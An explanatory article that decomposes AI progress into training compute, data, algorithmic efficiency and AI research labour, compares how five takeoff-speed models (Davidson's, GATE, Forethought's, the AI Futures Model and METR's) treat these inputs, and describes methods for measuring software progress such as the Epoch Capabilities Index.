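# Decomposing AI progress into compute, data, algorithms and AI research labour

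## The inputs to AI progress and how they combine

AI systems have improved quickly since 2020. Developers now train them with far more computing power, on better data and with better methods, and employ more researchers to find those methods. AI systems now do part of that research too. Decomposing AI progress means estimating how much of the improvement came from each of these inputs. Forecasters need the estimate because the inputs will not all keep growing at their past pace. Computing power depends on chip factories, electricity and budgets, while better methods depend on research. Forecasters who credit past progress mainly to computing power therefore have more reason to expect a slowdown when spending levels off than those who credit it mainly to better methods.

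These estimates go into takeoff models, which are sets of equations that turn assumptions about research, computing power and automation into a forecast of how fast AI will advance once it can do a large part of human work. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how many years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, from AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that training resources would have to grow by a factor of 10,000 between the two milestones. If they roughly triple each year, that takes eight years. When Davidson let AI speed up the research along the way, the median fell to about three years. Every such forecast therefore depends on assumptions about what makes training resources grow.

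### The inputs

A student who is preparing for an exam offers an everyday counterpart for each of the terms.

Training compute (T) is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It corresponds to the hours the student spends at the desk. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as having the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. According to its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

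Data (D) means the text, images and practice tasks a model learns from, and both their quality and quantity matter. They are like a student's textbooks and past papers.

Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new training method reaches last year's score with a third of the compute, A has tripled. In the student analogy, A is the method of study. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple gauge of its growth. The compute needed to match the training performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

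Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a developer can get the same result with half the training compute. A developer who doubles both training compute and algorithmic efficiency has four times the effective compute.

Research labour is the work of finding improvements. Human researchers (L) do some of it, and AI systems do the rest, which is called AI research labour (N). In the exam example, the human researchers are the teachers who devise study methods, and the AI systems are former pupils who have joined the staff. The amount of AI research labour depends on how capable the systems are and how many of them the developer can run at once. That number depends on the inference compute set aside for research (K).

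Experiment compute (E) is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. It excludes the final training run of a released model. In the teaching analogy, it corresponds to the hours that volunteer pupils spend trying out a new method before anyone recommends it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

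So the word "compute" covers training, experiments and running AI researchers, all of which use the same chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates these three uses but defines "effective compute" as the amount of research work that AI systems can do with a fixed stock of chips, measured in units of human researchers. Figures for effective compute in this sense are not comparable with figures in the training sense.

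### Two equations

Capability depends on efficiency, training compute and data:

C = C(A, T, D)

C stands for an overall measure of a model's capabilities, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The equation doesn't specify how the inputs combine. Researchers usually assume, as a simplification, that A and T affect C only through their product, effective compute, so doubling efficiency raises C as much as doubling training compute. This is true only if an efficiency improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs.

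The other equation describes where improvements in algorithms come from:

Ȧ = F(L, N, E, A)

The dot means a rate of change, so Ȧ is how much efficiency the field adds per year. That rate depends on human researchers, AI research labour, experiment compute and the level of efficiency already reached. A is on both sides of the equation because past discoveries affect later ones. They may supply tools for further work or use up the easy gains. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data, which are discoveries researchers can make only once.

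Many models bundle L, N and E into one index of research effort, R, and give the equation a specific form, which Tadepalli writes as

Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1 and allows for duplicated work: with λ = 0.5, doubling research effort raises the rate of improvement by only 41%. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find. With β = 1 and constant effort, researchers add the same absolute amount of efficiency every year, and the percentage growth rate halves each time A doubles.

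The exponents λ and 1−β are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If a 1% rise in A raises capability by 0.5% (an elasticity of 0.5), and a 1% rise in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.6% because AI systems do better research, then a 1% rise in A speeds up discovery by 0.3% along this route. Cunningham and colleagues add the direct effect of A on Ȧ to this indirect effect. With every outside input held constant, progress accelerates only if the total exceeds one, because the growth rate Ȧ/A rises only when Ȧ grows faster than A.

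### Growth accounting and the residual

Nobody observes A directly. Analysts infer it with a method that economists developed for national income. Growth accounting splits the growth of an economy's output into the parts that its inputs explain and a remainder. In the standard version that Barro (1998), in *Notes on Growth Accounting*, sets out, the formula is:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + residual

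The income shares serve as estimates of the elasticities, on the assumption that each input is paid what it adds to output. Suppose that output grows by 5% a year, capital by 6% and labour by 1.5%, and that capital receives a third of income and labour the rest. Capital then accounts for 2 percentage points of growth and labour for 1. The remaining 2 points are the Solow residual, named after Robert Solow, which economists usually interpret as technological progress.

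The residual, meaning the growth that inputs don't explain, can be large, and its share depends on which measure of growth is divided. *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) compared the decade 1869–78 with 1944–53. National output rose 13.25-fold and the combined input of labour and capital rose 3.81-fold, so output per unit of input rose 3.48-fold. In logarithms, this residual makes up about 48% of the growth in output. But population more than tripled, so output per head rose only about fourfold, while inputs per head rose just 14%. The residual therefore makes up about 90% of the growth in output per head. Abramovitz attributed it to a "complex of little understood forces". A decomposition of AI progress can likewise give different shares depending on which total it divides.

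The logarithms are needed because the factors multiply. Take a year in which training compute grows 4x and software 3x, where software progress means every improvement that does not come from more compute. Effective compute grows 12x. Starting from 1, compute adds 3 if it grows first (from 1 to 4) and software then adds 8. In the opposite order software adds 2 and compute adds 9. The credit depends on an arbitrary choice of sequence. Logarithms remove the problem, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

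ln 12 = ln 4 + ln 3, or 2.48 = 1.39 + 1.10 (with rounding)

Compute's share is 1.39/2.48, about 56%, and software's is about 44%. If software grows 10x instead, effective compute grows 40x, and the shares are about 38% for compute and 62% for software. The table also shows both cases with Epoch AI's current figure of 5x for training compute.

| Training compute, per year | Software, per year | Effective compute, per year | Compute's share | Software's share |
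|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 12x | 56% | 44% |
| 4x | 10x | 40x | 38% | 62% |
| 5x | 3x | 15x | 59% | 41% |
| 5x | 10x | 50x | 41% | 59% |

The estimated split between software and compute depends far more on the software figure than on the compute figure, and the software figure is also less certain. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, gave a best guess that software progress is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. If compute grows 5x a year, software's share over that interval ranges from 30% to 71%.

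Much of this uncertainty arises because analysts calculate the software figure as a residual. As Cunningham and colleagues describe the convention, analysts estimate how much capability a given amount of training compute would have produced without better algorithms, and attribute the rest to A. Any error in the measured inputs therefore carries over into the software figure. If effective compute grew 12x and training compute grew 5x instead of the estimated 4x, software grew 2.4x instead of 3x.

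The residual also includes the effect of any input that nobody measured. Barro notes that economists who ignore the rising education of workers will overstate the residual, because they count better labour as better technology. In AI, the omitted input is usually data. A model trained on cleaner text reaches a given score with less compute, and the saving is counted as algorithmic efficiency. Ho therefore thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer for what these estimates capture. The first equation separates A from D, but most published estimates of A include both, so "software progress" is a safer name for them.

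### Immediate sources and the causes behind them

Even a perfect set of shares would not explain why the inputs grew. Barro calls growth accounting a preliminary step towards the analysis of fundamental determinants. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) makes the same point by quoting the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas, who wrote that innovation, education and capital accumulation "are not causes of growth; they are growth". Training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency are likewise immediate sources of AI capability. The second equation gives the causes of growth in A, which are researchers, AI research labour and experiments.

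AI research labour should not be counted as a fourth input beside compute, data and algorithms, because it changes capability only by changing what goes into training. Two models trained with the same method, data and compute will be equally capable, whether a human or an AI system devised the method. AI labour can improve the algorithms, or it can improve the data, as when AI systems write training examples or build practice tasks. Adding AI labour today raises the current rate of improvement, and the level of A rises over time as the improvements accumulate.

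A chart that shows all four inputs side by side will count some progress twice, because the software gain already includes AI labour's contribution. In the earlier example, compute grows 4x and software 3x in a year. If software would have grown only 2x without help from AI systems, then AI labour multiplied the software gain by 1.5, which is about 16% of the total in logarithms. Adding that to 56% for compute and 44% for software gives 116%. A consistent chart keeps compute at 56% and splits software's 44% into 28% that would have happened anyway and 16% that depended on AI.

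Unlike the outer division, that inner one compares the actual year with an imagined year without AI help, and the effects measured by such comparisons need not add up to the total. If AI researchers could have achieved nothing without chips for their experiments, then removing those chips would eliminate the same 16% as removing the AI researchers. Each is fully responsible for that 16%, so a chart that credited both in full would again exceed the total.

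Chips raise the same problem on a larger scale. The 56% attributed to compute covers only the final training runs. A company that doubles its stock of chips can also double its experiments and the number of AI systems it runs as researchers, but whatever these discover is counted under software. The 56% therefore understates the chips' total contribution.

Barro adds that growth accounting is most useful when the forces behind the growth of inputs are largely independent of those behind technology. In AI they are closely linked. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips for training, experiments and AI researchers. Earlier improvements in software therefore caused some of the growth in training compute. The 56% in the example is correct as arithmetic, but a forecaster can't infer from it how much compute companies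 would have bought if their algorithms had not improved.

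## How five takeoff models represent the inputs

To make a forecast with the previous section's research equation, Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β), a forecaster still has to choose what goes into research effort, which inputs grow on a fixed schedule, and which respond to AI progress. Five published models make these choices differently. The equations below use A for software efficiency, where the original papers use S. They also use Q for the total stock of computing power, from which training (T), experiments (E) and AI researchers (K) all draw.

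One comparison helps with all five. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

Ȧ/A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

When A rises by 1%, new ideas become harder to find, which lowers this growth rate by β%, but better AI may also do more research. The strength of this feedback, h, is the percentage by which R^λ rises when A rises by 1% and the stock of computing power stays the same. The earlier condition for accelerating progress, a total elasticity above one, then becomes h > β. If h is smaller than β, progress slows unless more chips or staff increase research effort.

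### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built his 2023 model on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework. Its premise is that some amount of computing power, however large, would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the methods of 2020. By AGI he means AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Better software only lowers the amount of compute required. The model therefore tracks one main quantity:

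effective compute of the largest training run = A × (FLOP per dollar) × (dollars spent)

Together, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent give training compute, T.

How much AI can automate depends mainly on this quantity. In Davidson's best guess, AI trained with 10^32 effective FLOP can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and AI trained with 10^36 can perform all of them. One effective FLOP here equals one FLOP used with 2020 software. The evidence for the size of this 10,000-fold gap, mentioned in the previous section, is indirect. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which implies that it is roughly 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and animals suggest only about 100-fold. He considers anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold plausible.

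To turn automation into faster progress, the model uses three production functions, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each converts capital, human labour and effective compute into output, given the current level of automation. All three have the CES form, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Economists use it to describe how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. For two equally important tasks it is

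Y = (½ X₁^ρ + ½ X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of work on each task. If ρ = 1, work on one task fully replaces work on the other. If ρ is close to 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, in which 1% more work on a task always adds the same percentage to output. If ρ is strongly negative, output depends almost entirely on whichever task gets less work.

Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5. Suppose AI takes over one of the two tasks, and the people who used to do it move to the other task and double the work done there. If AI only keeps pace with them, total output doubles. If AI labour then becomes unlimited, the term X₁^ρ shrinks to zero and output reaches eight times its starting level. It can't rise further because people still do the other task. In general, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)³. The range is 1.25 to 1.95 for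 20% automation and 4 to 64 for 75%.

The same formula covers research, with research work per year in place of economic output. Some tasks can be done only by machines and equipment, not by people or AI. In software research, Davidson treats the computing power used for experiments as this equipment. A shortage of chips can therefore slow research no matter how many AI researchers there are.

Davidson then fits the research equation to historical data. Each doubling of cumulative research spending goes with about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, or about 5 doublings of hardware FLOP per dollar. In the model, investors "wake up" to AI's value when it can readily automate 6% of tasks. Davidson expects cumulative software research to grow by about 25% a year from then on, even without AI's help, so software efficiency (A) grows by about 31% a year (25% × 1.25).

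In the model, AI progress speeds up software research, hardware research and economic growth, and a larger economy spends more on training. Population and general productivity follow paths set in advance. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, crossing the gap takes about 12 years if AI does none of the work and about 5 years if it does some. The three-year median mentioned earlier comes from many simulations with varied inputs, and the middle 80% of their results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median date for AGI was 2043.

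One of those inputs, the past growth rate of software efficiency, now looks dated. Davidson assumed that efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years, or growing 1.3x a year, and called this conservative. Ho's best guess for software progress is 10x a year. A user can change Davidson's figure, but two omissions are built into the model's structure. Davidson did not model data, so a shortage of good text or practice tasks can't slow progress in the model. He also ignored delays between developing AI and using it. At every time step the model multiplies the whole training run by the newest value of A, so a discovery immediately improves every working AI system without anybody training a new one.

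### GATE: AI research inside a whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, takes over Davidson's link between effective compute and automation but puts more of the economics around it. Its equation for software, with the exponents renamed to match those above, is

Ȧ/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

where I is the money spent on software research and θ is a constant. An equation of the same form, with its own constants, covers hardware efficiency. Both growth rates also shrink as efficiency approaches a ceiling that the user chooses. If the ceiling for software is a million times the starting level, growth has lost half its underlying strength once A has risen a thousandfold, since that is half the distance in logarithms.

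Money is the only research input in *GATE*, so the equation has no separate terms for human researchers, AI researchers or experiments. AI affects research indirectly: it automates work, the economy produces more, and some of the extra output pays for research. In the notation above, h is zero unless higher output leads to higher research budgets. *GATE* uses this simplification to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately, but it makes the model less informative about AI research labour than its detailed treatment of the economy might suggest.

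*GATE* models chips in more detail. The stock of computing power grows with new purchases and loses about 30% a year to wear and obsolescence. Software improvements raise the value of every chip already installed, while hardware improvements apply only to new ones. Costs rise more than quadratically with the pace of investment, partly because a new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. *GATE* also includes a limit on usable computing power from the heat that chips give off.

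An imaginary planner, who tries to maximise the present value of people's consumption, divides the effective compute between training and running AI. Training adds to the largest run continuously:

growth of the largest run per year = effective compute allocated to training that year

In this model, a new algorithm raises only the value of compute that developers add afterwards, whereas in Davidson's it immediately multiplies the value of the whole training run. Developers must therefore add more compute to benefit from a better algorithm. Compute they have already used keeps its full value, as if each new model could continue from the last. This simplification does little harm while training budgets grow exponentially, because the most recent additions then make up most of the total.

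Running a model for longer can partly replace training it for longer. *GATE* multiplies the size of the training run by ι^(1/m), where ι is the extra computing power used per task and m is between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a hundredfold increase in running compute has the same effect as a tenfold larger training run. Developers can usually increase running compute by only a few factors of ten.

Effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can perform. This share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, from its present level at the start of the gap to 100% at the end. If AI can do 4% of tasks today and the gap is 10,000-fold, each tenfold increase in effective compute inside the gap adds 24 percentage points.

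With its median parameters, the model reaches AGI in 2034. Epoch AI does not present such results as its own forecasts. It recommends the model for studying the broad dynamics of automation and considers the quantitative predictions much less reliable. The model omits both the quantity and the quality of data, and it treats an algorithmic improvement as equally valuable at every scale of training.

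### Forethought's model of software alone

Davidson and his co-author Houlden removed the economy, hardware research and chip purchases in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start at the moment when AI can fully automate AI research. To make this concrete, they suppose that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. From then on, computing power stays constant. Three equations describe what follows:

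Ȧ = a R^λ A^(1−β)

R = N^α E^(1−α), with E constant

N = d A

Here a and d are constants, and α measures how much research effort depends on labour rather than experiments. In the last equation, AI research labour is proportional to software efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the research labour that the same chips supply. One number therefore represents both training efficiency and the amount of work that trained systems can do, although the two need not rise together.

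Combining the equations gives h = λα, so progress accelerates if λα is greater than β. Forethought writes this condition as r > 1, where r = λα/β is the returns to research when only AI labour can grow.

Suppose λ = 0.5, α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which makes r equal to 1.2. When A doubles, AI research labour doubles too, but research effort rises only 1.52x because experiment compute has not changed. After allowing for duplicated work, this raises the rate of discovery 1.23x. Harder ideas reduce the growth rate by a factor of 1.19. Overall, A grows 3.5% faster than before, so its next doubling takes slightly less time than the last.

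The 900-fold increase in labour matters far more at these values. It multiplies the initial pace of software progress by 900^0.3, or 7.7, close to Forethought's median estimate of 8. The later acceleration is also short-lived, because r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling until software reaches its limit. If that limit is 33 doublings away (a factor of about ten billion), r drops from 1.2 to below 1 after six doublings. Progress then slows, though it may still be much faster than today.

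Forethought's model includes data in its broad definition of software, along with fine-tuning and techniques for using AI models after training. It therefore cannot distinguish an explosion driven by new algorithms from one driven by AI-written training examples.

The authors use the division of past progress only to convert software gains into years of ordinary AI progress, so it does not affect the simulated software path. They assume that half of recent progress came from computing power and half from software. Eight years' worth of software progress in one year therefore counts as four years of total progress. If software's true share were 62%, as in one of the earlier examples, it would count as five years, and at 44% it would count as three and a half.

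The published results give about a 60% chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about a 20% chance of compressing ten years or more. Both figures are conditional on no new chips arriving and on people not pausing the work to check it. The main version leaves out the time needed to retrain models. In a variant, developers use part of the software progress to make training runs shorter, and the broad conclusion stays the same.

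### The AI Futures Model: coding, experiments and taste

Forethought's equation treats research labour as a single quantity. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who also wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, separate coding ability from research taste, their term for the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. They released their model on 31 December 2025 and published updates on 2 April and 16 August 2026.

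Research effort is the product of taste, written τ here, and experiment throughput, X:

R = τ × X

Ȧ = δ τ X A^(1−β)

Throughput is the number of useful experiments a company can carry out. It depends on coding labour and experiment compute through a CES function with ρ close to zero (−0.155), so each can partly make up for the other. Both have diminishing returns. In the December version, ten times as much coding labour counts as only 3.2 times as much, and ten times as much experiment compute counts as 4.5 times as much.

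Coding labour is itself a CES combination of many tasks, with ρ = −2, so the tasks that AI can't yet do slow the whole process considerably. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute and eventually reaches 100%. The modellers set the company's computing power and human staff in advance as time series, and allocate fixed percentages of the computing power to training, experiments and AI coders.

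Taste, or skill at choosing experiments, makes the model's feedback much stronger late in the process. A median researcher has a taste of 1 and the best researchers have about 3.7, so an experiment chosen by the best is worth about 3.7 times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. AI systems' taste rises as a power of effective compute, (TA)^m, and the company starts to rely on the AI systems' taste when it exceeds that of its staff.

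Suppose that AI has taken over research completely, and that throughput and training compute stay fixed. Taste then grows as A^m, which gives

Ȧ/A ∝ A^(m−β)

so h = m. If m is greater than β, better taste alone produces runaway growth: each improvement in software makes AI better at finding the next one by more than enough to offset harder ideas. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity, although physical limits would eventually end it. With Lifland's median values in December 2025, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315, so the condition failed. Each doubling of A would take 5% longer than the one before. But the inputs are uncertain, and 38% of his simulations met the condition.

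Forethought estimates that progress would probably accelerate, while Lifland estimates that taste alone probably would not accelerate it. These estimates are compatible because the taste-only condition is harder to meet. It excludes improvements in coding, whereas Forethought counts any increase in AI research labour, including more copies, and allows for capability gains. The full AI Futures Model can produce a rapid takeoff even without a taste-only singularity, because coding continues to improve and computing power continues to grow.

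The most important milestone is the Automated Coder, AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The first version estimated the effective compute this requires from time horizons, which measure how long the tasks AI can complete would take a human. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both underestimated progress in coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

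The August version added estimates based on companies' revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies engineers' output. In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated present uplift at 2x, which means AI adds 1x to an engineer's own output. He expected this addition to double every five months and the Automated Coder to arrive at an uplift of 20x. The addition would then have to grow from 1x to 19x, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival around May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, though the same people chose the inputs for each.

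The AI Futures Project also changed how software improvements take effect. The August version explicitly simulates the leading model's training run, because developers have to train a model before they can use a new training method. This slowed the predicted takeoff. The website now shows capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index by default, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding a fixed number of points. The forecasters made this change because they increasingly doubt that a single number for training compute can determine capability, a concern that applies to all five models.

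The model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks that modelling data directly would delay the milestones somewhat, particularly if AI-generated data proves hard to rely on.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa reduced the number to eight in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa was particularly concerned about the role of time horizons. One assumption about how quickly they will grow could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and researchers cannot yet measure long horizons well enough to tell whether that assumption is right.

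His model has two equations:

Ȧ = (L/(1−f))^α Q^ζ A^(1−β)

f = σ(v × ln(QA/M))

L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, M is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises with capability. Human labour and computing power follow schedules set in advance. The model uses a single series, Q, for computing power in both training and research, so it can't represent a company that moves chips from one to the other.

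Humans do only the tasks that AI can't, and AI finishes its tasks so quickly that they never cause delay. With 50% automation, each remaining task gets twice as much human attention, and with 99% automation it gets a hundred times as much. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much the slow part of a program limits its speed.

Large gains in labour produce much smaller gains in research in Kwa's model, because the exponent on labour, α, is small. Near the middle of the ranges Kwa uses, α is about 0.21 and ζ, the exponent on computing power, is about 0.69. With these values, automating 99% of the work multiplies labour by 100 but research output by only 2.6, while ten times as much computing power multiplies output by 4.9. A forecast that appears to be about automation therefore depends heavily on computing power. In Kwa's simulations, too, computing power adds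 more to research output than labour does.

Once AI has automated most tasks, the share left for humans shrinks approximately as A^(−v), so the feedback is h = vα. Kwa's highest values for v and α give h = 0.67 × 0.35 = 0.23, which is below his lowest value for β, 0.3. Software alone therefore can't sustain accelerating growth anywhere in those ranges. Kwa made the model cautious on purpose, and for the same reason he assumed that AI never automates quite all of the work and never develops superhuman research taste.

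In METR's model, the median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. Most simulations show research output 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035, and AI efficiency 1,000 to 10 million times as high. A higher β or slower automation delays the automation date most. The model starts with software efficiency growing 5x a year in January 2026. It has no separate term for data, so any data gains in that figure count as software. It also assumes that improvements in training take effect without a new training run, and that efficiency in running models rises at the same rate.

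### What happens if computing power stops growing

Suppose that companies worldwide replace worn-out AI chips but add no computing power, and continue to hire researchers. Four of the models then predict slower progress, for different reasons. Forethought's results don't change, because Davidson and Houlden already assumed constant computing power.

In the Full Takeoff Model, FLOP per dollar and spending no longer enlarge the training run, so software improvements alone have to close the 10,000-fold gap. At Davidson's rate of 31% a year, this would take 30 years without help from AI, compared with 8 years in his simple calculation. At 10x a year, it would take 4 years. Neither figure is a forecast, because AI would speed up the research, the fixed supply of chips for experiments would slow it down, and the 10x rate comes from years when that supply was growing rapidly.

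A halt in computing growth slows software research less in *GATE*, because the model's equation for that research has no term for experiments. Research slows only when weaker economic growth leaves less money for it. The planner can also shift chips from running AI to training it, and the training run keeps accumulating compute even with a fixed stock of chips. In the earlier case, training compute grows 4x a year and software 3x. If computing power then stops growing and training keeps the same share of it, the largest run still grows 5.5x in the first year, although the rate later falls towards 3x. A forecaster who took this result literally would underestimate the immediate effect of a halt.

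In Forethought's scenario, full automation has already happened, and the result depends on whether r is above 1. If computing power stopped growing today, before full automation, the model's assumption that half of past progress came from computing power would offer a rough guide. The pace of progress would halve at first. Software progress would then slow too, because it had depended on a growing supply of experiments.

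The AI Futures Model gives the widest range of outcomes. The Automated Coder arrives later because only software still adds to effective compute, and the fixed limit on experiments restricts what extra coders can contribute. The outcome after full automation depends mainly on taste. Software progress can still keep accelerating on the existing chips in simulations where m is greater than β, but it gradually slows in the others. The training runs in the August version make any such takeoff slower than the December version would suggest.

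Freezing computing power removes the strongest driver in METR's model. With values in the middle of Kwa's ranges and his hiring schedule, a freeze in January 2026 would leave software efficiency about 30 times as high after five years, compared with 3,125 times if efficiency grew 5x a year. Automation continues, but the exponent on labour is too small for it to make up for the missing chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns (2025)* makes progress depend even more on chips, because it uses experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress and leaves out research labour. On a steady path, software efficiency grows in fixed proportion to experiment compute, so any slowdown in chips slows both parts of effective compute. Using OpenAI's projected computing power, which grows more slowly than before, the paper finds that AI would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability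 seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. This estimate relies on the assumption that more or better researchers could not compensate for slower growth in compute.

### Choosing a model for a question

| Model | What drives software research | Data | AI research labour | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Full Takeoff Model | Human labour, AI labour and experiment compute | Left out | Grows with automation and effective compute | None; new software takes effect at once |
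| *GATE* | Money | Left out | No separate term; AI raises research budgets | Continuous training; past compute keeps its value |
| Forethought | AI labour, with fixed experiment compute | Part of software | Proportional to software efficiency | None in the main version; included in a variant |
| AI Futures Project, AI Futures Model | Research taste, coding labour and experiment compute | Improves in proportion to algorithms | Separate terms for coding and taste | Simulated training run since August 2026 |
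| METR | Human labour on tasks AI can't do, and total computing power | No separate term | Frees humans for the remaining tasks | None; new software takes effect at once |

Estimating the time between partial and full automation requires a model in which hardware, software and spending all grow, such as the Full Takeoff Model. GATE is better for studying how investors or governments might change that growth, though it is more useful for the direction of their effects than for dates. Forethought's model is narrower. It covers what AI could do with existing chips after taking over research, but not when AI would take over research.

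The AI Futures Model is useful for studying the order and timing of research milestones. Because it represents a training run explicitly, policymakers can also use it to compare rules that would reduce the computing power available for AI development. METR's model has eight parameters, which makes it easier to see which assumption changes a predicted date, but Kwa designed it for the period before AI surpasses the best researchers.

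Each of these models needs a figure for past software progress as a starting point, but none measures it. Davidson used 1.3x a year, Kwa used 5x, and Forethought assumed that software had been doubling every three months, which is 16x a year. The figures differ partly because of what each counts as software and partly because of the evidence available at the time.

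## Measuring software progress apart from training compute

Most published estimates of software progress measure how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. On a chart of capability against training compute, better software shifts the curve to the left, and analysts try to measure the size of the shift. For each model they need a release date, a figure for training compute and a measure of capability.

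Release dates are public. A language model's training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 8.4×10^23 FLOP. Many developers keep these figures secret, so analysts must estimate them. Capability is also difficult to measure, but for a different reason.

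### A capability scale that outlasts its benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because older models score close to zero on a new test and the leading models soon reach the top of it. Few tests are therefore suitable for comparing a model from 2020 with one from 2025. Scores near the ceiling also hide progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that halving a model's remaining errors takes about 90 times as much training compute, so a rise from 96% to 98% can reflect a very large improvement.

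Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(s × (C − d))

C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

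On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an easy benchmark with d = 0 and s = 1, the formula gives them scores of 83% and 93%. On a harder one with, say, d = 2.5 and s = 3, it gives 6% and 61%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on the first benchmark and 55 on the second.

The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models scored on both an old benchmark and a new one connect the two, so the index can compare models that share no benchmarks. Only differences on the scale matter, so the researchers set its zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common sense. The public index uses the same approach with different units. The fit doesn't use dates or training compute, so analysts can study how capability relates to both without having assumed the relationship in advance.

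Between 2023 and 2025 the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The rate hardly changed when the researchers dropped benchmarks at random. But a single number doesn't show how models specialise. For example, Claude models do better than their index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

### Fixing capability and tracking the compute needed

The most direct method chooses a level of capability and follows the smallest training run that reaches it. Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied it to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took most compute estimates from Epoch AI and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, the procedure is:

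1. Find the first model to reach the score and note its training compute.
2. Find every later model that reached it with less compute than any model before.
3. Plot the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates and fit a straight line.
4. Convert the slope of the line into a yearly factor.

There were 31 qualifying models for a score of 30, and five of them set the line between December 2024 and September 2025. The line fell by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, so the compute needed to reach that score fell about 17x a year.

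Estimates from other scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x. The median was 16x, and an average using Scher's own weights was 57x. After also considering earlier research, Scher settled on 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Ho and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure on narrow bands of their own index and found 2x to 400x, with a median of 10x. They considered the method quite unreliable.

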